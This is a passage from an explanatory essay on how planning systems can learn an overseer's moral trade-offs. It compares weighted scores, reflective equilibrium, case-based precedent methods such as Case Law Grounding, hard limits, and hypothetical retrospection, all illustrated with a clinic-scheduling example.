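GenEth still carries a verdict from one case to others. Its principle applies to any two actions that differ by the same amounts on each consideration, even where a further fact would have changed the experts' minds. Alcaraz and colleagues call GenEth's representation flat because it treats every consideration as the same kind of thing and doesn't represent modifiers separately.

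The method also requires consistent examples, so if two verdicts contradict each other, somebody has to remove one before learning can begin. That may be practical for a few dilemmas that ethicists have discussed at length, but it would be much harder with ordinary overseers, who often contradict themselves on close cases.

### When people accept cutting in line

Neither system shows how members of the public handle exceptions. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied the familiar rule of waiting your turn in line. They wrote 25 short scenarios in which somebody wants to go to the front for a particular reason. Twelve were set at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. Of the 407 people who took part online, 301 passed the attention checks.

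In these scenarios, the same delay to other customers can be acceptable in one case and not in another. A customer who has dropped a spoon can probably get another one without queuing, and a customer who only wants tap water can usually do the same. A customer who wants to buy a soda has to wait, even if serving them would take no longer than pouring the water. A weight on delay alone therefore can't explain both verdicts.

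Awad and colleagues propose that people combine three ways of thinking: applying the rule, weighing the consequences, and considering what everyone could agree to. One test of agreement is to imagine that everybody felt free to act the same way. If every customer who dropped a spoon went straight to the counter, the line would hardly slow down, but if everyone who wanted a soda did, there would be no line.

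To capture this, the study asked participants to judge whether cutting in was acceptable and to estimate the delay, the benefit to the person cutting in and the harm to the others. It also asked what would happen if people were always allowed to cut in. These answers are finer features of the kind Schwarz recommends. The last one can't be measured from a single case, however detailed the description, because it concerns everybody who might do the same.

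The researchers represent the judgements with an extended form of a conditional preference network, which stores preferences that hold only in certain circumstances. For instance, someone might prefer red wine to white if the meal includes meat. For the clinic, an example would be "if the telephone line is down, prefer the shorter wait". This approach explicitly drops the assumption of preferential independence. However, the basic form of the network ranks options but doesn't measure how much better one is than another, so the clinic can't use it to work out how many patients a shorter wait is worth.

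In later work on the same problem, a model with this structure predicted about 79% of judgements correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method with no theory of moral thinking built in, did equally well. The structure made the predictions easier to explain but no more accurate. A harder test of whether judgements carry over would be to train the model only on judgements about the deli and the bathroom, then have it predict judgements about the airport.

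### Reflective equilibrium

Suppose the clinic's overseer really prefers B to A and E to F. The first verdict requires a ratio above 0.2 and the second requires one below 0.2. When the logistic model is fitted to both, the best ratio is exactly 0.2, which gives each option a probability of one half even though the overseer was firm about both choices.

A person who noticed the conflict would have more options. John Rawls described the process in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The person starts with considered judgements, meaning those made in conditions that favour good judgement and not, for example, while frightened or with something to gain. They then look for principles that would account for those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they can revise the principle or withdraw the judgement, and they continue until the two fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.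 It is provisional, because a new case can create another conflict.

Judith Jarvis Thomson changed her judgement on the original trolley case, although the case itself had stayed the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she had helped to establish the view that a bystander may turn the trolley towards one person, but she later argued against it by imagining a third option, in which the bystander could turn the trolley towards themselves. Few people would do that, and Thomson argued that they are therefore not entitled to sacrifice a stranger.

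Ross was less willing than Rawls to give up judgements. Rawls held that every conviction is open to revision, however firmly someone holds it. Ross regarded our main moral convictions as knowledge that philosophy should not overturn, and wrote that "loyalty to the facts is worth more than a symmetrical architectonic".

Either view leaves a program that adjusts only the weights looking very limited. When a verdict conflicts with the score, there are at least four possible responses:

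- change the weights
- change the features or the form of the score
- ask the overseer to reconsider the verdict
- leave the conflict unresolved until there are more cases.

The program can make only the first response. It treats the list of features as fixed and each verdict as either correct or a random error. It cannot detect when the overseer would withdraw a verdict after seeing what that verdict implies.

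The clinic could add the other responses by showing the overseer both choices together and pointing out that the gap between the plans is the same. The overseer might explain that a wait becomes dangerous after a day, which is a reason for a curved penalty. Or they might realise they had hardly thought about the four patients when they chose B, and change their answer. The clinic should also let them keep both verdicts without explaining why. People can be talked into consistency, and a question that presents the conflict as a mistake would push them towards whatever form of score the designer chose.

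A standard objection to reflective equilibrium is that it can make prejudices more consistent without making them any better. If all of someone's starting judgements share a bias, principles that fit them will share it too. Two people who start from different judgements may also end up with different principles. Making one overseer's views consistent is therefore no substitute for the clinic asking other people, including those who wait.

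### Do edge cases teach anything about ordinary ones?

Learning from edge cases relies heavily on judgements carrying over to other cases. Designers look for unusual cases because ordinary ones provide little information about the weights, and then use the learned weights in every case. But people may judge an unusual case as they do because of the features that make it unusual, so the judgement may not carry over to ordinary cases.

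Ross noticed a version of this problem. People usually keep a promise because they made it, with no thought of the total consequences. The theory that only consequences matter gets its appeal from exceptional cases where keeping a promise would be disastrous. A program trained only on those cases could easily learn that promises have no weight of their own, and would then break them for the slightest gain.

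An extreme value of an ordinary feature can mislead in the same way. Suppose the overseer's real penalty for waiting is the curved one, 0.006 times the square of the hours. From the choice between A and B, a program learns a ratio of 0.24, which matches the overseer's view of that choice exactly. The program is then used for a more ordinary decision.

| Plan | Score with the learned ratio | Score by the overseer's own standard |
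|---|---|---|
| 98 patients, 7 hours | 96.3 | 97.7 |
| 97 patients, 2 hours | 96.5 | 97.0 |

The planner leaves out a patient to shorten a wait that the overseer hardly minds. The overseer counts each hour of waiting between 10 and 30 hours as a loss of 0.24 points on average, but each hour between two and seven as a loss of only about 0.05. Because the planner learned from a judgement about a long wait, it penalises short waits too heavily.

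People may also think about unusual cases differently from ordinary ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that we often follow simple rules without much thought in everyday situations, and reason more carefully when deciding whether to override a rule. If so, verdicts on edge cases and on ordinary cases come partly from different processes, and weights that fit one kind of verdict may not fit the other. This is still a proposal about moral psychology, but it would explain why both of the usual ways to program ethics have trouble with exceptions. Awad and colleagues point out that explicit rules are too general to handle exceptions, and that a system trained on examples will err when an exception looks nothing like its training cases.

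Edge cases are still useful because they are often the only way to discover that a feature matters, and Ross would accept that this finding carries over to other cases. Some edge cases also involve ordinary circumstances, such as the quiet road where He and Dragan's simulated car crashed because of its weights. A judgement on a case like that, where ordinary considerations are closely balanced, is a better guide to everyday decisions than a judgement on a storm or an epidemic.

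The clinic can also test how far a judgement applies to other cases. It could keep the difference between two plans fixed and reduce both waits a little at a time, from 30 and 10 hours down to 22 and 2. With the curved penalty, the overseer would switch from the shorter wait to the extra patients when the longer wait fell below about 27 hours. The clinic could then repeat the original choice with one circumstance changed for both plans, such as the telephone line. If the overseer switches in the first test, the objective needs a curved penalty. A switch in the second test means it needs an interaction or an exception.

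The clinic could run a broader check by learning weights from the flagged cases alone and using them to predict the overseer's verdicts in random audits of ordinary plans. If the predictions are much worse there than on flagged cases held back from training, the weights should apply only to plans like those they were learned from. For other plans, the planner can keep its old weights and refer the case to the overseer, or look for the most similar past decision, as in reasoning from precedent.

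## Can past cases guide decisions without being reduced to weights?

Suppose the clinic's overseer rejects any plan in which someone waits more than 24 hours, however many patients the clinic would see. When they choose plan B (96 patients, 10 hours) over plan A (100 patients, 30 hours), a program that learns weights infers that the trade-off ratio is above 0.2. But no ratio represents the overseer's rule well. The planner would prefer 96 patients and 23 hours to 100 patients and 25 hours only if the ratio exceeded 2. With a ratio that high, it would also choose plan C (90 patients, 2 hours) over B, leaving out six more patients to shorten a wait the overseer had accepted.

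The clinic could instead keep the judged plans and the overseer's reasons, and decide each new case by its similarity to the old ones. Lawyers and moral philosophers reasoned this way long before planners existed.

### Casuistry and precedent

Casuistry settles moral questions by examining the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a general theory. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) trace the name to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries. Many modern scholars rejected the practice because people could manipulate it by looking for a case that supports the answer they want. Some medical ethicists still defend it and compare difficult cases with clear ones.

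Common-law courts, such as those in England and the United States, add the idea that a past decision binds later courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* explains that this can include decisions the later court thinks were wrong. A court that faces a relevant precedent has three options:

- **Follow it:** the cases are the same in all relevant respects, so the court reaches the same result.
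- **Distinguish it:** the court points to a difference in the facts that justifies a different result.
- **Overrule it:** a court with enough authority declares the old decision wrong, and it stops being binding.

A court that distinguishes a precedent must keep every condition in the old ruling and add a new one, and the narrower ruling must still support the old result. Suppose the clinic's overseer rejected A while the telephone line to the doctor was down, and recorded the ruling as "no waits above 24 hours". A later plan has a 26-hour wait, but the line is working. The clinic can follow the precedent and reject the plan, or narrow the ruling to "no waits above 24 hours when the line is down". A would still be rejected under the narrower ruling. If the line had been working when the overseer rejected A, the clinic couldn't make this distinction and would have to overrule the old decision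 to accept the later plan.

The clinic can therefore add exceptions as they come up, without having to foresee them. In a talk on machine ethics, *Piecemeal knowledge acquisition for computational normative reasoning*, Canavotto (2023) proposed building a machine's norms from separate decisions in this way, with a robot childminder as a possible application.

A precedent's scope is often unclear. In one well-known case, someone fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the manufacturer was liable. That ruling might cover drinks, everything people consume, or any article that could injure someone if carelessly made. Similarly, the rejection of A might apply to 30-hour waits, to waits above 24 hours, or to any wait long enough to be dangerous. The overseer's reasons help to settle this, so the clinic should record them.

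### What a past case settles without weights

Some conclusions from a past case require neither weights nor a measure of similarity. The overseer preferred B to A. If the next choice is between 100 patients with a 32-hour wait and 97 patients with a 9-hour wait, the first plan is no better than A in number of patients or waiting time, and the second is better than B in both. If the overseer always wants more patients and shorter waits, is consistent, and faces the same circumstances, they must choose the second plan.

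This inference doesn't require every hour of waiting to count the same. Unlike a weighted sum, it also lets the overseer prefer E (100 patients, 22 hours) to F (96 patients, 2 hours) after the new road opens.

The drawback is that most new cases fall between the old ones, so someone has to judge which old cases are close enough to count.

### Case Law Grounding

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested a way of making such decisions that they had first described in 2023:

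1. **Retrieve.** A language model turns the text of each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** A person or a language model marks each of these as a precedent, or as not applicable because an important circumstance is different.
3. **Decide.** The program derives the verdict from the past decisions in the selected cases. In this binding version, the person who selected them cannot override the result.

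In one task, participants decided whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The study involved 35 members of the Reddit communities and 60 online workers from two groups, one that had seen toxic content but not been targeted by it and one that had also been targeted. For comparison, Chen and Zhang had people and language models make the same kinds of decision using written guidelines. They counted a decision as accurate if it matched the community's real decision or the group's real ratings.

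| Community or group | Gain over guidelines, people | Gain over guidelines, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 points | 20.8 points |
| Reddit: Coronavirus | 23.3 points | 23.9 points |
| Reddit: Games | 16.0 points | 32.9 points |
| Reddit: AmItheAsshole | 3.3 points | 10.6 points |

The gains are in percentage points, and all are statistically significant except those in the last row. AmItheAsshole's moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, and Chen and Zhang suggest that this left less for precedents to clarify.

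After selecting precedents, participants also gave their own verdicts, which didn't have to agree with the precedents. In the four groups where the binding method helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than guideline-based ones, so merely showing people similar cases wasn't enough. In AmItheAsshole, again the exception, free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than guideline-based ones.

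The comparison favours precedents in two ways. People who used them saw the community's verdicts on 15 similar cases, while people who used guidelines saw none, so some of the gain may come from this extra information. Accuracy was also defined as matching the community's decisions, which gives an advantage to a method that copies its past decisions. The results show that precedents can reproduce a group's standards, but they don't show whether those standards are good.

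The best number of cases to retrieve also varied by group. Accuracy levelled off after three or five cases for some groups but was still improving at ten for Games. Retrieving only one to three cases gave unpredictable results, probably because a small change could exclude the one relevant precedent.

### Building a collection of cases

A new clinic has few past cases to learn from. *Case Repositories* describes how to create more, using the example of an AI system that answers legal questions.

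Feng and colleagues started with 33 "seed" cases, many of them from a legal advice forum on Reddit. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt. They then held six online workshops with 20 legal experts. The experts considered five types of response, such as refusing to answer, giving general advice or asking a follow-up question, and discussed what made each one appropriate. For the game company, it mattered where the company operated, whether children played its games, and what data it collected.

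Next, the language model GPT-4 rewrote the seed cases, varying one of these dimensions at a time. In three versions of the game company's question, the advertisers collect no data, collect it separately, or share it with the company. Finally, members of the public would rate how appropriate each response was and how likely it was to harm them or others. They could also edit cases that were unclear or made no sense.

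The clinic could do the same with the rejection of A. Overseers might say that the telephone line and the patients' health matter, and a program could generate eight plans, with waits of 30, 27, 25 and 23 hours, each with the line up and with the line down. An overseer who rejects every wait above 24 hours would accept only the two 23-hour plans. From these eight judgements, the clinic could tell that the limit lies between 23 and 25 hours and that the telephone line doesn't affect it.

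### Which likenesses count?

Caputo (2026) argues in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* that judges and AI models both extend past decisions to situations nobody foresaw. Theories of how judges should do this can therefore help people who design AI systems. Two theories are especially important to the argument.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that a judge should first look for interpretations that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Caputo compares this to Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that judges should reason by analogy from case to case, using modest principles that people can accept without agreeing on the deeper reasons. Two of the clinic's overseers might both reject A, one because long waits are dangerous and the other because they are unfair to remote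 villages. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. Caputo compares Sunstein's view to the approach of Feng and colleagues, with whom Caputo has since begun working.

Caputo thinks that each approach has a gap. A principle such as "be fair" leaves the model to decide what fairness means. Cases are more specific, but Caputo makes three criticisms of current case-based methods:

- Any two cases are alike in infinitely many ways, and the method doesn't explain which likenesses matter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a father who takes off his hat before entering a church to show his son how to behave. The boy can't tell from this alone which parts of the action to copy.
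- Experts choose the dimensions along which cases vary, which leaves out considerations that only other people would notice.
- A model could in theory work out the relevant dimensions from examples alone, but it would need cases covering almost every possibility, which is impracticable.

Caputo's remedy is to combine principles with cases. People first choose principles, and a language model then generates cases that test what each one means. People judge these cases and explain their verdicts. If people who started from different principles reach the same verdict, that verdict becomes a fixed point for later decisions. Higher-order principles would help resolve conflicts, for example by protecting minorities from the majority's preferences.

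The clinic's overseers might choose the principle that nobody should wait long enough to be in danger. Verdicts on waits of 20 to 30 hours would give "danger" a definite meaning. The principle, unlike the rejected plans alone, would explain why a working telephone line might justify an exception.

The criticisms seem stronger than the remedy, which Caputo acknowledges still needs experiments. The problem of choosing dimensions also remains after the experts are removed. If a language model generates the cases, those cases determine which differences people get to consider.

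### How weights come back

A program that looks for the most similar past case has to measure likeness. The simplest measure for the clinic is

distance = √((difference in patients)² + (difference in hours)²).

Suppose the clinic has two past cases. The overseer rejected plan A and approved plan G, which had 92 patients and a 20-hour wait. The program gives each new plan the verdict of the closer case.

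| New plan | Verdict with waits in hours | Verdict with waits in minutes | Overseer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: 100 patients, 22 hours | Reject | Approve | Approve |
| H: 92 patients, 25 hours | Approve | Approve | Reject |

In hours, E is 8 from A and 8.2 from G. In minutes, it is 480 from A and about 120 from G, so the nearest case switches from A to G and the verdict changes, even though the plans are the same. To prevent this, the designer has to decide how many patients count as much as an hour when comparing cases. That number is a trade-off ratio in another form. An embedding has the same problem, but its weights are harder to see because they are spread over a long list of numbers.

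Likeness alone puts H on the wrong side of the limit in either unit, because H sees as many patients as G and its wait is halfway between G's and A's. Applying the overseer's reason, that A's wait was above 24 hours, gives the right answer in both new cases. A collection of cases can therefore be much more useful if it records reasons as well as verdicts.

Weights have a smaller role here than in a planner's score, though. They determine which past case is closest, but each case keeps its own verdict, so a program with enough cases can learn limits and exceptions that no weighted sum could represent. However, it may need many more judgements.

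### Conflicting precedents

Because people often reverse their judgements on close cases, a large collection will contain nearly identical plans with opposite verdicts. Case Law Grounding looks for a consensus among the selected precedents and breaks ties by a fixed rule, which is a form of voting. Courts rely instead on their hierarchy, in which a lower court can distinguish a higher court's decision but cannot overrule it. The clinic could similarly let any overseer distinguish a past verdict but allow only its managers to overrule one.

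It also has to decide how binding the verdicts should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that institutions often treat their past decisions as binding, while individuals usually feel free to reconsider theirs. Consistency is a good reason to treat two villages alike, but it doesn't justify repeating a mistake. If an overseer once approved a 28-hour wait because they misread the number, the clinic shouldn't impose 28-hour waits on other villages for the sake of equal treatment.

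### Searching through millions of plans

A court decides one case at a time, but a planner may have to compare millions of plans. If a language model compared each plan with 15 past cases, as in Case Law Grounding, a million plans would require 15 million comparisons. A weighted sum needs only a few multiplications per plan, and its simple structure often lets a search program rule out large groups of plans at once.

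One compromise is to search with weights and then check a shortlist against past cases. Checking 20 plans would take 300 comparisons. But the shortlist contains only plans that score well under those weights. If the ratio is 0.1, all 20 might have waits above 24 hours, which the precedents rule out. The planner could reduce this risk by drawing the shortlist from several plausible sets of weights. For a rule as clear as the overseer's, building the limit into the search is simpler.

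### Hard limits with weights inside them

The clinic can use clear rejections to set a limit and learned weights to choose among the plans that meet it:

1. The program looks for a pattern in the rejections and asks the overseer to confirm the limit, here 24 hours.
2. The planner discards every plan that exceeds the limit.
3. It chooses the remaining plan with the highest weighted sum.
4. The program learns weights only from comparisons between plans that meet the limit.

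The last step prevents the program from counting the same objection twice. If the overseer rejected A because of the limit, the rejection is not evidence that the ratio of 0.1 was wrong. With that ratio, the planner now chooses B over C, by 95 to 89.8. After the road opens, it chooses E over F, by 97.8 to 95.8, as the overseer wants. If the clinic had added the limit and also raised the ratio to 0.3, the planner would choose F, by 95.4 to 93.4, and four patients would be left out even though the limit had already solved the problem.

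This design is sensible because the clinic's limit is simple enough to write as a rule, while the trade-off below it is better learned from examples. As Alcaraz and colleagues point out, handwritten rules are easy to understand but require people to foresee every complication, whereas a program can learn complicated standards that nobody can easily read.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing framework with a similar structure, Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems, which maximises an ordinary reward subject to a moral principle. The paper notes that sometimes no plan satisfies the principle. In a storm, for instance, every plan might leave somebody waiting 26 hours. The clinic could then fall back on choosing the plan with the shortest wait or calling the overseer.

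When waits are uncertain, the clinic also has to decide how much risk of exceeding a limit it will accept. For example, flooding might turn a 22-hour wait into a 30-hour one.

### Looking back from each possible outcome

Kolker and colleagues' planner handles uncertainty with hypothetical retrospection, an idea from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the decision was acceptable given what they knew when they made it. This lets a planner compare plans under several moral theories without converting everything into one unit.

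For each possible outcome of a plan, the planner constructs an argument that the plan was right. A moral theory defeats this argument if some other plan meets both of these conditions:

1. It has a possible outcome that is better according to the theory.
2. The theory would also have favoured it in advance, given the probabilities.

A plan's non-acceptability is the probability of its defeated outcomes, summed across the theories. The planner chooses the plan with the lowest non-acceptability. Designers can rank the theories, in which case an objection based on a lower-ranked theory doesn't count if a higher-ranked theory supports the plan.

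Suppose the clinic uses two theories, one that favours seeing more patients and one that forbids waits above 24 hours. Under Plan E, the clinic sees 100 patients and the longest wait is 22 hours, but there is a 10% chance that a flood will raise it to 30 hours. Under Plan B, the clinic sees 96 patients and the longest wait is certain to be 10 hours.

| Ranking of the theories | Non-acceptability of E | Non-acceptability of B | Plan chosen |
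|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.1 | 1.0 | E |
| Limit first | 0.1 | 0 | B |

E is open to objection only if the flood happens. With equal ranking, B is open to objection in every outcome, because E always sees more patients. Ranking the limit first removes the objection to B. An overseer who rejects any wait above 24 hours would presumably want this ranking, but it is so strict that the planner would still choose B if B saw only ten patients and the chance of a flood were 1%.

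Equal ranking has the opposite weakness, because the planner checks which plan lets the clinic see more patients but ignores how many more. B's non-acceptability would be 1.0 even if the clinic saw one fewer patient under B than under E. The method avoids weights here partly by discarding information the clinic needs.

If every plan is certain to exceed 24 hours in a storm, the limit can't separate them, but the planner would still pick the one that sees the most patients. That plan could have a 60-hour wait, so the clinic might want to add another theory that favours shorter waits.

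Kolker and colleagues illustrate their method with Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, Hal has a 16% chance of surviving until his next delivery if he waits. If he steals, his chance is 75%, but Carla has a 25% chance of dying. One theory aims to minimise deaths and the other forbids stealing. When the two theories rank equally, waiting has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, because it breaks the law in every outcome. By this measure Hal should wait, although waiting leads to more expected deaths (0.84 compared with 0.5).

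In a larger version, Hal might be arrested on the way or leave money for Carla. The planner chose to steal when its decision was based only on Hal's and Carla's welfare, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. It still chose to steal when the researchers added a ban on stealing, ranked equally with welfare, although non-acceptability rose to 0.237. So the verdict can depend on how much detail the designer includes in the model.

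This version had only 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner took less than a tenth of a second. But Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially with problem size, and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. The clinic could use it to compare a few shortlisted plans on a day when flooding is likely, but not to search every possible route.
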